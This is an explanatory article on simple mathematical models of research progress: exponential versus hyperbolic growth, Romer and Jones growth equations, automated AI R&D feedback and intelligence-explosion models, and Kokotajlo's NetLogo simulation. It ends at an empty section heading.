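# Exponential growth, superexponential growth and singularities in simple models of research progress

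## Growth patterns, feedback and the choice of what to count

Models of research progress use a few equations or a short computer program to describe how the pace of discovery depends on earlier discoveries. Economists have used such models since at least the early 1990s to explain the long rise of technology and population. Writers on artificial intelligence now use them to ask what happens when AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Such a loop can produce steady growth, growth that keeps accelerating or a burst that fades, depending on fairly small differences in the assumptions.

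Suppose a laboratory spends twelve months on its first project, a new instrument. Each finished project makes all later work 20% faster, a gain called the project's bonus. But the laboratory began with an easy project, and later ones need more work. If each project needs 20% more work than the last, the bonus and the extra difficulty cancel, and the laboratory finishes one project a year indefinitely. If each needs 32% more, the projects take 12 months, then 13.2, then 14.5, and progress slows. If each needs only 8% more, they take 12 months, then 10.8, then 9.7, each a tenth shorter than the one before. The total never exceeds 120 months, so in this model the laboratory finishes infinitely many projects within ten years.

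A bonus can also be access to new work. The instrument may allow experiments that nobody could attempt before, and some of them will be easy, so the difficulty of the next project rises more slowly. *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, a program by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, combines both kinds of bonus with a dwindling supply of easy projects. It also drops the generous assumption of a fixed 20% gain and instead assumes that the faster a task already goes, the more projects it takes, on average, to speed it up again.

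An activity has diminishing returns when doubling the inputs less than doubles the output, and increasing returns when it more than doubles the output. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for diminishing returns in research. The first is that easy discoveries run out, which has raised the labour needed to keep up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. The second is that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The bonuses push research towards increasing returns.

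### Growth patterns as lists of doubling times

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth, the yearly percentage gain keeps rising, and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Some superexponential growth reaches a finite-time singularity, a date by which the modelled quantity passes every finite level. Hyperbolic growth, the best-known example, occurs when the rate of progress is proportional to the growing quantity raised to a power greater than one.

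Starting each pattern with a doubling that takes ten years gives these lists:

| Pattern | Successive doubling times (years) | Years for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Years for 100 doublings | Shape on a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 20, 40, 80 … | 10,230 | about 10³¹ | Rises ever more slowly |
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 100 | 1,000 | Straight line |
| Superexponential without a singularity | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | 29 | 52 | Bends upwards, never vertical |
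| Hyperbolic | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 19.98 | just under 20 | Bends upwards towards a vertical line at year 20 |

On a logarithmic plot, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same height, so the step from 1 to 10 looks the same as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and any upward bend means that the percentage growth rate is rising.

Both superexponential lists of doubling times start with 10 years and then 5, and they first differ at the third doubling. In one list, the doubling times are 10 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Their sum grows slowly but without limit, so the quantity eventually reaches every finite level but is still finite at any given date. The doubling times in the halving list add up to 20 years, so the quantity passes every finite level within that time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*,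 argues that a common way of modelling AI research conflates these two kinds of growth. His example is a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows faster than any exponential, roughly as e raised to 0.05 times the square of the number of months, but it stays finite at every date.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple mechanism, which Ord retells, that would make each doubling take half as long as the one before. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research behind it. Once speed has doubled, the digital researchers work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. The doubling times 2, 1, 0.5 … add up to four years. Solomonoff's example leaves out diminishing returns and the time it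 takes to build a new generation of chips.

Real doubling times rarely fall so neatly. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists the doubling times of the human population from the year 0: about 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40, reaching 6.4 billion people in 2000. Each doubling took less time than the one before, though it added twice as many people. These figures rule out a steady exponential over the whole period, but five doubling times that fall this unevenly cannot show whether the sequence, continued indefinitely, would have a finite sum.

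The phrase "doubling time" becomes ambiguous once growth accelerates. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate three meanings, using a model in which AI efficiency feeds back into AI research with a particular strength and the doubling time is 4.5 months. If that means the time to double while adding the present amount each month, the singularity falls after 11.5 months. If it means the time to double at the present percentage rate, the singularity falls after 16.7 months. If it means the time the next doubling will actually take, with the acceleration included, the singularity falls after 19 months. Li, Gao and colleagues offer these dates as illustrations, not forecasts, which seems right, since the choice of definition alone can lengthen the time to the singularity by more than half.

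### Feedback, acceleration and singularity

The claim that research feeds on itself can mean that finished work helps later work, that this help is strong enough to make growth accelerate, or even that the acceleration leads to a singularity. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim does not settle whether the stronger ones are true.

Forethought shows with a small calculation how feedback can exist without acceleration. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and puts a tenth of the output back in as new input. That adds 2 units to 200, a growth rate of 1%. Later the system has 400 units of input. If it now produces 40 units of output, it adds 4 to 400 and still grows at 1%, so growth is exactly exponential. If the 400 units produce 80, the growth rate rises to 2%, and if 800 then produce 320, it rises to 4%. If the 400 units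 had produced only 30, growth would have slowed to 0.75% with the feedback still in place. The outcome depends on how many times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Economists write this number as r, and one can call it the returns to research. Chan and colleagues state that, with fully automated AI research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates "for as long as this condition holds" if r is above 1.

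That last condition matters because r can change. A value above 1 today is evidence of current acceleration, but a singularity requires the acceleration to continue, strongly enough, through infinitely many doublings. No measurement over a finite period can establish that.

Fast progress by itself also does not show that feedback is strong. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a research system in which each gain in capability raises later productivity while further progress gets harder. Growth becomes self-amplifying when the first effect outweighs the second. In his basic model, more money, computing power or human effort speeds up progress without changing that balance, because it multiplies both effects equally. A well-resourced programme can therefore advance quickly with weak feedback, and growth can look ordinary for some time after a system becomes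 self-amplifying.

Statistical work by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ask how many separate improvements an observer must see to tell a constant rate of arrival from one that rises with each improvement. They assume that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the starting rate and the size of the suspected speed-up. Even under these favorable conditions, the observer needs about four times as many improvements if the speed-up from each is one-eighth as large. Real observers see papers and product releases, some of which turn out to be wrong, so their task must be harder.

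### What a singularity in a model means

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve has a singularity, where population becomes infinite, on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted in October 2026, a month before that date, that the population was still finite.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the modelled quantity will really go to infinity; they expect the model to stop matching reality at some earlier point. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues likewise read "infinite progress in finite time" as the place where the model breaks down. The usual reason is that the equation leaves out a limit. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially at first, but growth slows as food and space run out, producing an S-shaped curve. Hyperbolic growth can also be the beginning of such a curve. In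 the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to slow growth far before the singularity in any natural finite system, though they add that nobody knows where this point lies for automated AI research. Burtsev's model includes a limit explicitly. As capability nears a finite frontier, progress becomes so hard that self-amplification stops.

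A hyperbolic model can be useful even if it fails before the date of its predicted singularity. In the hyperbolic list that ends in year 20, an abrupt ceiling at eight times the starting level would make the model fail two and a half years early. With a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level, the model would hold until about a week before the date, and eight of its ten doublings would fall within the last five years. A hyperbola may therefore describe a very large change even if it covers only a short period. A fair test, proposed by Ord, is whether the hyperbola fits some substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives such as an exponential. He also borrows from physics the view that a singularity in the equations marks a point where some effect missing from the model must take over.

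Genewein and colleagues observe that "the Singularity" has become a common name for the outcome of any very rapid AI take-off, including exponential ones, whose equations contain no singularity.

### The choice of measure

So far "the quantity", usually written A, has meant whatever a model tracks. The choice of quantity affects which growth pattern appears. When the laboratory described at the start finishes one project a year, its count of finished projects grows linearly, while its working speed, which rises by 20% with each project, grows exponentially. Both describe the same history, because the count is proportional to the logarithm of the speed.

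Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, are logarithms of an underlying quantity. The ratio of two players' values of that quantity gives the odds that one beats the other, and every 400 rating points multiply those odds by ten. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace, and some papers conclude that chess AI improves only linearly. Ord replies that one could equally call the improvement exponential if one counts the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking a logarithm can even turn acceleration into deceleration. If a score grows as the tenth power of time, for example, its growth speeds up but the growth of its logarithm slows down.

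Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth and can turn superexponential growth into exponential growth, but it cannot remove a singularity. On the hyperbolic list, the logarithm of A to base 2 is the number of doublings so far, which is one by year 10, two by year 15 and three by year 17.5. Infinitely many doublings happen before year 20, so the logarithm also passes every finite level by then. Ord extends the point to any two measures where each can grow without bound only if the other does. People who disagree about whether growth is superexponential may therefore just be using different units, but switching from A to its logarithm cannot resolve a disagreement about whether the equations contain a singularity.

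A singularity may disappear when progress is measured on a scale with a ceiling. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system makes one error in every 100 tasks, and the number of tasks between errors grows hyperbolically, reaching 200 after ten years, 400 after fifteen and infinity after twenty. The error rate then falls in a straight line from 1% to zero, by 0.05 percentage points a year. The number of tasks between errors has a singularity in year 20, when reliability reaches 100%. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first published description contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

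In Kokotajlo's simulation, the number of completed projects tends to grow at a rate somewhere between exponential and superexponential. The simulation also tracks the percentage of tasks that research has sped up. Like many measures, this one has a ceiling, and it usually rises from 0 to 100 roughly linearly, with some jumps.

A better-known case is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks progress by the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Ord treats this measure as related to the mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, but could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

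In models of AI research, A often stands for computational efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, rather than for intelligence. Efficiency is easier to measure, but its relation to ability is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, ability would grow linearly if each equal step in ability needed ten times the compute, and exponentially if ability rose in proportion to compute. They leave open which of these holds, or whether the truth lies in between. Burtsev defines his scale as the average logarithm of the fall in cost over a fixed set of tasks, so steady progress on it means an exponential fall in cost. He warns that the scale is "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

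No measure is correct for every purpose, but some are more relevant to a feedback loop than others. Whatever makes the next round of research faster or more productive drives the loop. More or faster digital researchers do that directly. A longer time between failures may also help, but as Ord says of such measures, the quantity going to infinity is a duration, not a speed. A singularity in that duration gives little reason to expect the research cycle to shrink towards zero.

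## Models with one equation

Once a modeller has settled on a quantity A, the simplest assumption is that its present level alone determines how fast it grows. The symbol dA/dt stands for that speed, the amount A gains per year at a given moment. Most simple models of research feedback start from a power law:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. If A doubles, the speed stays the same when p = 0, doubles when p = 1 and quadruples when p = 2. Some authors, including Ord, write r for this exponent, which can be confused with the returns to research, also called r.

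### Solving the power law

To solve the equation, one divides both sides by A^p and adds up the changes from the starting level A₀. For every p except 1, the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

When p lies between 0 and 1, the bracket grows by the same amount each year and A rises as a power of time, eventually as the square of time if p = 0.5. Such growth has no upper limit, but its percentage rate falls towards zero. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks instead, and A equals one divided by a power of it. The bracket reaches zero, and A passes every finite level, after a time

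T = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the exponent.

| p | First doubling (years) | A after 10 years | A after 50 years | A after 90 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 2.25 | 12 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.72 | 148 | 8,100 | none |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | year 100 |
| 2 | 5.0 | diverged | – | – | year 10 |

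After ten years, the curve for p = 1.1 is only 5.5% above the exponential, although it is heading for a singularity. Even the curve for p = 0.5, whose percentage growth rate keeps falling, is only 17% below the exponential. The curves are harder still to tell apart for an observer who does not know k in advance. An exponential that grows at 10.5% a year instead of 10% reaches 2.87 after ten years, the same as the p = 1.1 curve, and differs from that curve by 1.4% after five years.

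If g is the current percentage growth rate of A, which equals kA₀^(p−1), then T = 1/((p−1)g). The time to the singularity therefore depends only on how fast A is growing now and how far p exceeds 1. At 10% growth a year, the singularity is 20 years away if p is 1.5, 100 years away if p is 1.1 and 200 years away if p is 1.05. When p is close to 1, a small error in p can move the predicted date by a century or change whether the model predicts a singularity at all.

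### Between exponential and hyperbolic growth

In the power law, all superexponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of powers, using a test that works for any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A). If A is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

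If this integral is finite, there is a singularity at time T; if it is infinite, A stays finite at all times. A singularity also requires the speed to stay positive as A increases, because A stops rising if the speed falls to zero. For the power law, the integral is finite exactly when p is greater than 1.

If dA/dt = kA log A, with the natural logarithm, the percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is superexponential. If u = log A, then du/dt is the percentage growth rate of A, so du/dt = ku and u grows exponentially. A is therefore the exponential of an exponential. Starting at 2.72 with k = 0.1, A again grows by 10% a year at first. It reaches 15 after ten years, about 1,600 after twenty and a 65-digit number after fifty, but it is finite at every date. The integral also has no upper limit, because in terms of u it is the integral of 1/u, which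 is log u.

Slightly stronger feedback does produce a singularity. If dA/dt = kA(log A)², then u = log A satisfies du/dt = ku², so u and A both diverge in finite time. The rules that give superexponential growth without a singularity therefore lie in a narrow range between A and any higher power of A. Ord nevertheless thinks A log A could arise in practice, for example if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that even slight duplication or depletion could move a model out of this range. Superexponential growth without a singularity becomes much more common when each cycle of improvement takes a minimum time.

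The test depends on how the speed behaves as A goes to infinity. If the speed is proportional to A² until A reaches one million and proportional to A from there on, growth is faster than exponential at first but then becomes exponential. Conversely, a model can have a singularity that would be hard to notice. If dA/dt = 0.1e^A and A starts at zero, A diverges after ten years but is still below 20 one second earlier.

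### Romer's assumption and Jones's correction

Economists have argued about the exponent for more than three decades. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, took A to be the number of designs for new goods and assumed that

dA/dt = δHA

H is the human capital used in research, which Romer measures by education and training, and δ is its productivity. Any number of people can use a design at once, so every researcher can draw on all earlier designs. In Romer's account, an engineer today has the same human capital as an equally educated engineer a century ago but achieves more, because she can study the problems solved in the past hundred years. A patent stops others from selling an invention but not from learning from it.

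With a fixed H, this is the power law with p = 1, and A grows exponentially. Romer writes that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result" of his model. He chose an exponent of 1 partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were shrinking. If research had diminishing returns to A, skilled people would gradually move to manufacturing, where their productivity would keep rising in proportion to A, and growth would slow. Romer regarded the choice between these cases as an empirical question.

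His equation also makes the growth rate of A equal to δH, so doubling the research workforce doubles the growth rate. If the workforce itself grew by a constant percentage each year, A would grow as a double exponential. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial economies contradicts this dependence on scale. Alwyn Young makes the same argument in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, writing that research effort in the rich countries rose after the Second World War while growth rates stagnated or fell.

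Jones's modified equation, in the notation that Ord uses, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. The duplication effect λ is at most 1; at λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. The depletion effect β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as A grows. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes two ways past research can affect new research: it can help, like standing on the shoulders of earlier researchers, or hinder, like fishing in a pond where each catch leaves fewer fish. With β = 0.5, past research still helps in absolute terms, since a doubling of A lets the same researchers add 41% more each year. But because A is twice as large, their percentage contribution falls by 29%. With β above 1, the same researchers add less each year even in absolute terms as A grows.

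A constant workforce therefore gives the power law with p = 1 − β. For any positive β, growth is slower than exponential, though A still rises without limit. For A to grow at a constant percentage rate, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If the workforce grows at a rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β. With λ and β both at 0.5, a workforce that grows by 2% a year produces 2% annual growth in technology. If β is 1 and λ is still 0.5, the same workforce growth produces 1%.

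Jones gets exponential growth by assuming that population grows exponentially, rather than by choosing a special value of p. He traces the result to work in the 1960s. William Nordhaus derived it in 1969 and called it "peculiar".

### Automated research on fixed computing power

Romer and Jones both treat the supply of human researchers as something that technology does not directly enlarge. Automation removes that separation. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people can, let C be the computing power devoted to it, and let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use that power. A doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many digital researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

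dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the power law again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

The condition also follows without the algebra. In Jones's steady growth, technology doubles r times each time the workforce doubles. After automation, doubling technology also doubles the workforce, which supports r further doublings of technology. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

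The examples below all start from growth of 10% a year.

| λ | β | r | p with constant human labour | p after automation | Growth after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | As the square of time |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Singularity after 100 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Singularity after 50 years |

Automation raises the exponent by λ in every row, but only the last two rows reach a singularity. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI progress, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce superexponential growth. Every row meets the first definition. The date of the singularity does not depend on r alone. The last two rows have the same r, but p − 1 is twice as large in the last row, and the singularity comes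 in half the time.

The model's behaviour depends heavily on the step L = CA. Copies of one AI system share the same training and blind spots, so doubling their number might not double the useful labour. If labour grew only as A^0.7, the third row's exponent would fall from 1.1 to 0.95, and growth would be slower than exponential. But Ord points out that the model covers only gains in efficiency. AI systems could also do research that makes their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound. METR researchers say the most uncertain relationship in their own model is the effect of better AI models on the pace of algorithmic progress. The measured values of r given later are subject to the same uncertainty.

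The derivation also assumes that computing power, C, is fixed. Growth in C would raise k without changing the exponent p, unless AI progress itself funds the additional chips. In that case, C becomes part of the feedback loop and p changes.

### Roth's toy model

The computer scientist Aaron Roth reached a sceptical conclusion from an even simpler model. He lets R be the total research done so far and I the intelligence of an AI system that does the research. Research accumulates at a speed equal to intelligence, and intelligence depends on accumulated research:

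dR/dt = I, with I = f(R)

If returns are linear (I = R), intelligence grows exponentially. In Roth's step-by-step version, it doubles at every step and passes 10³⁰⁰ within a thousand steps. If I = √R, each doubling of intelligence needs four times the research, and intelligence grows only linearly with time. If I = log R, intelligence is still below 17 after a million steps, and reaching 30 would take about 370 billion steps. Between the square-root and linear cases, intelligence accelerates but grows more slowly than an exponential. For example, if I = R^(2/3), it grows as the square of time.

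Roth concluded that an exponential intelligence explosion requires research on intelligence to have no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. The mathematics is right, but linear returns, where each unit of research adds the same amount of intelligence, are not the natural upper limit. In many technologies, an improvement is more naturally a percentage, such as a trick that makes a program run 10% faster. If each unit of research multiplies I by a constant factor, I is an exponential function of R. The model then becomes dI/dt = cI², where c depends on the size of that factor, and it has a singularity.

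Roth's model is a special case of the automated Jones model, with λ = 1, fixed computing power and returns of the form I = R^α. Doubling cumulative research then doubles output α times, so α is the returns to research, r. Research accumulates according to dR/dt = R^r, and intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I^(2 − 1/r). At r = 0.5 the exponents in these growth equations are 0.5 and 0, so research accumulates as the square of time while intelligence rises linearly. The exponents are equal only at r = 1, where both are 1, and both exceed 1 when r > 1.

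### Feedback that switches on gradually

All these models assume that AI systems do either none of the research or all of it. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the change from none to all as a sudden switch. Computer speed has risen exponentially with the time engineers spend on it. If the engineers run on computers, the time they experience, y, passes faster as the machines get faster, and dy/dt = e^y. This is the equation whose solution remains below 20 until the last second. The speed of the computers, e^y, follows the power law with p = 2 and diverges at the same date as y.

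In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, from his book *Superintelligence*, a system's intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving the system divided by its resistance to improvement. If human effort is a constant c and I is currently growing exponentially, the resistance must be falling as 1/I, so dI/dt = cI. Once the system adds its own intelligence to the effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. For large I, this is approximately I², so the exponent is 2.

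SDM (2020), in *Modelling continuous progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaced the switch with a dial. Before AI greatly speeds up AI research, the argument runs, there will be AI that speeds it up moderately, and before that slightly. The equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + s·f(I)·I)·I

Here f(I) is the share of its intelligence that the system can usefully apply to improving itself, and s is the overall strength of the feedback. The share rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and d sets the steepness. It passes one half at the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broadly human-level abilities. A system four units short of AGI can apply 12% of its intelligence to improving itself if d = 0.5, but practically none if d = 5. As d grows further, the curve approaches Bostrom's sudden switch.

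In one set of runs in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, the gradual version with d = 0.5 reached AGI at time 1.5, while the abrupt version reached it after time 2, because partial feedback sped up the earlier stages of the gradual version. Gradual feedback therefore gives more visible warning before AGI but also makes it arrive sooner.

SDM also tested a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. SDM scaled the model so that its starting growth matched the world economy, with a doubling time of about 23 years, and called this assumption "irresponsible". With gradual feedback, successive doublings then took about nine years, four years and one year. With an abrupt switch, two doublings took 23 years each and the next took about a year. Christiano's pattern can therefore occur in the model, but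 this is weak evidence that it will occur, since SDM chose the settings by hand and deliberately made the feedback strong.

The steepness changes the approach to the singularity but cannot prevent it, because for any positive s and d the usable share eventually nears 1 and the equation behaves like dI/dt = sI². By the integral test, whether a singularity occurs depends only on how the equation behaves at high I. If the usable share eventually fell in proportion to 1/I, the system's own contribution to the effort would level off, and growth would become a faster exponential, without a singularity. This model excludes that case by assuming an S-shaped curve, on which the usable share rises towards 1.

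### Chollet's argument for linear progress

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both assume that progress is already exponential. The AI researcher François Chollet disputes this in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He argues that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet physics did not advance faster between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He concludes that exponentially growing effort has produced roughly linear progress, because early researchers make the high-impact discoveries that require little effort.

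Chollet illustrates this with a simulation of a field that contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and takes a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the greatest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interprets this as an exponential decline, in which each new researcher contributes a fixed fraction of what the previous one did.

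His numbers fit a slower decline better. The second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, but the third achieves 79% as much as the second, and in an exponential decline these ratios would be equal. If researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, total impact rises as the square root of total effort until they have collected about two-thirds of all the impact in the field. This rule predicts about 816, 338 and 260 units for the first three researchers, close to the simulated values. While this holds, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the growth rate. After that, progress slows sharply as the discoveries run out. The simulation therefore supports diminishing returns and eventual exhaustion, but it never produces the linear progress that Chollet wants to explain.

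Chollet's second model concerns an AI system that rewrites itself. Each discovery adds to its knowledge, and more knowledge shortens the search for the next one, but each discovery has less impact than the last, by a constant factor. Total knowledge then approaches a ceiling, the speed of research levels off, and progress per unit of time falls towards zero. In continuous time, dA/dt is proportional to A(M − A), where A is the knowledge gained so far and M is the ceiling. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve. Growth is close to exponential at first, as Chollet allows, and ends in stagnation because the model assumes there is a finite amount to discover about intelligence. He acknowledges that new paradigms open new pools of discoveries, but he models the paradigms in the same way, as draws from a finite and increasingly difficult stock.

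His claim about linear progress does follow from a stronger assumption about difficulty. Suppose difficulty rises exponentially with A instead of as a power of A:

dA/dt = L^λ e^(−cA)

If L grows exponentially at a rate n, A eventually rises linearly, by λn/c a year. If the same progress is measured by B = e^A, then dB/dt = L^λ B^(1−c), which is Jones's equation with β = c, and B eventually grows exponentially at the rate λn/c. On this account, Chollet's linear progress and Jones's exponential progress are the same process measured on different scales.

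*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that keeping up the two-year doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Measured in doublings, progress has been linear and sustained by rapidly growing effort, as Chollet would expect. The paper describes the growth as exponential, which it is when measured in transistors per chip. Chollet's judgement about physics is harder to place on either scale because he gives only an impression of its progress. He says he has not gathered data to test his model.

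The choice of unit is no longer arbitrary when research is automated, because growth then depends on how much research labour an advance provides. If labour grows in proportion to B, as when B is the efficiency of AI systems on fixed computing power, growth explodes whenever λ exceeds c. If labour grows only in proportion to A, the exponential rise in difficulty outweighs the added labour, and A grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

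## A computer simulation of projects, bonuses and new directions

Choosing the exponent p in dA/dt = kA^p also determines the growth pattern. One can instead specify what individual research projects need and what they give back, then see which pattern results. Daniel Kokotajlo did this in *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, using NetLogo, a programming environment for simulations. He hoped for at least a minor insight into intelligence explosions, the speed of AI take-off or the role of bottlenecks. He measures progress by the number of completed projects, N.

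### How the program works

Each project is a list of tasks of various types, such as forty measurements, ten calculations and two proofs. The program randomly generates the projects, the speed of work on each type of task and the bonuses. It typically uses exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. Some types of task are impossible at first, so civilisation, the single research community in the program, can complete only projects that do not need them.

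When civilisation finishes a project, the program picks a random set of task types, draws a new speed for each and keeps it if it beats the best speed so far. If civilisation can do five measurements a day, a draw of eight raises the speed to eight, while a draw of three changes nothing. A bonus can also make a type of task possible for the first time, which opens a new research direction. The user chooses how many task types can never get faster and how many can get faster only after technology reaches a set level.

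Kokotajlo offers four rules for the amount of research that goes on at once:

- "All projects all the time" lets every feasible project advance together, as if science had ample funding or excellent planning.
- "100 doable projects" represents a fixed research budget.
- A rule for learning by doing raises effort as the number of completed projects grows.
- The remaining rule raises effort with the average speed of current technology.

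Three features of the program produce diminishing returns. Projects appear on a display, and those further from its bottom left corner need exponentially more tasks of exponentially more types. The faster civilisation already does a task, the less likely a new draw is to improve on that speed. Quick projects also finish early, which leaves the slow ones. Bonuses produce increasing returns in two ways, by speeding up later work and by opening new projects, some of which are easy.

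### Impressions from a handful of runs

Kokotajlo describes his findings as vague impressions from a handful of runs, each of which could take a minute or so. He had not compared the settings systematically and did not know how much the results varied by chance. Growth usually fell between exponential and superexponential. Some of these runs followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot and then fairly quickly turned almost vertical.

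The share of task types that research had sped up rose roughly linearly, which is compatible with exponential growth in the number of projects because the share cannot exceed 100%. Suppose each project improves a random 1% of task types. After N projects, the share improved at least once is about 1 − e^(−N/100). If N starts at 10 and doubles every seven years, the share starts at 10% and rises to 18%, 33%, 55%, 80% and 96% at seven-year intervals.

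Progress sometimes stagnated, but only very early in a run, and Kokotajlo never saw it stagnate after steady exponential growth. Growth continued even when a substantial fraction of task types was off limits. This left him without an explanation, because he had thought for a while that progress took off once civilisation could do and improve almost all types of task. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, would suggest such a takeoff, because removing the last few bottlenecks brings large gains. For example, if a fifth of a job never gets faster, the whole job can become at most five times faster.

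The settings mostly changed how long a run took, and rarely the shape of its curve. He had expected progress to slow a lot under "all projects all the time" and "100 doable projects", because neither rule makes effort depend on past success, but he still seemed to get singularities. The result puzzled him, and in the discussion under the post he called it his largest update so far. He remembered reading that past growth is best explained by an economic feedback loop, in which technology supports a larger population and economy, which support more scientists. His runs suggest that a singularity might not need such a loop, but they are not evidence that past growth happened without one.

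### Doubts and objections

Kokotajlo's most specific worry was that the results, which seemed robust to the settings on the screen, might depend on probability distributions he had chosen hastily in the code. He also doubted the assumption that each project has exactly one list of tasks, because a researcher can often replace a lot of one kind of thinking with a little of another plus a brute-force search by computer. He had never seen an S-shaped curve, but he wondered whether that was only because he had not looked for one. In the later discussion, he allowed that some of his apparent singularities might have been the steep middle part of such curves.

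One commenter asked what a single program could establish. If a thousand programmers each wrote a model of technological progress, one could count how many showed exponential growth followed by stagnation, but a single model is only one sample. The model also has no time scale, so the tasks might run out next year or in 100,000 years. Kokotajlo agreed that the model could not predict a date, but he hoped it could still support the general expectation that a long period of exponential growth is more likely to end in acceleration than in a slowdown, unless growth is close to physical limits. Supporting that expectation would require models from many programmers, though, because repeated runs of one program share the same hidden assumptions.

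Another commenter suspected that the program excludes special projects, whose bonus would make every other project's tasks instantly solvable. The commenter also pointed out that the program models civilisation as a whole, so it cannot show whether progress happens inside one company or across many. Kokotajlo replied that he had wanted to test different criticisms of the intelligence explosion. Some critics say the argument treats intelligence as one thing instead of many skills, or that it needs a general AI system instead of many specialised tools. His program assumes neither and still seems to produce an explosion. He had never given those criticisms much weight, so the result changed his views only slightly.

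Another objection was that the curves looked hyperbolic, much like the long-run record of world output. On this view, the program shows a large speed-up without a break in the trend, which forecasters such as Paul Christiano already expected. *Modelling Continuous Progress* calls such growth "continuous, but fast": the industrial revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia, but it can belong to a single hyperbolic trend. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but he recalled a few runs in which steady exponential growth turned into a singularity. Without the data from those runs, nobody can tell which description fits better.

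### How the best of many draws improves

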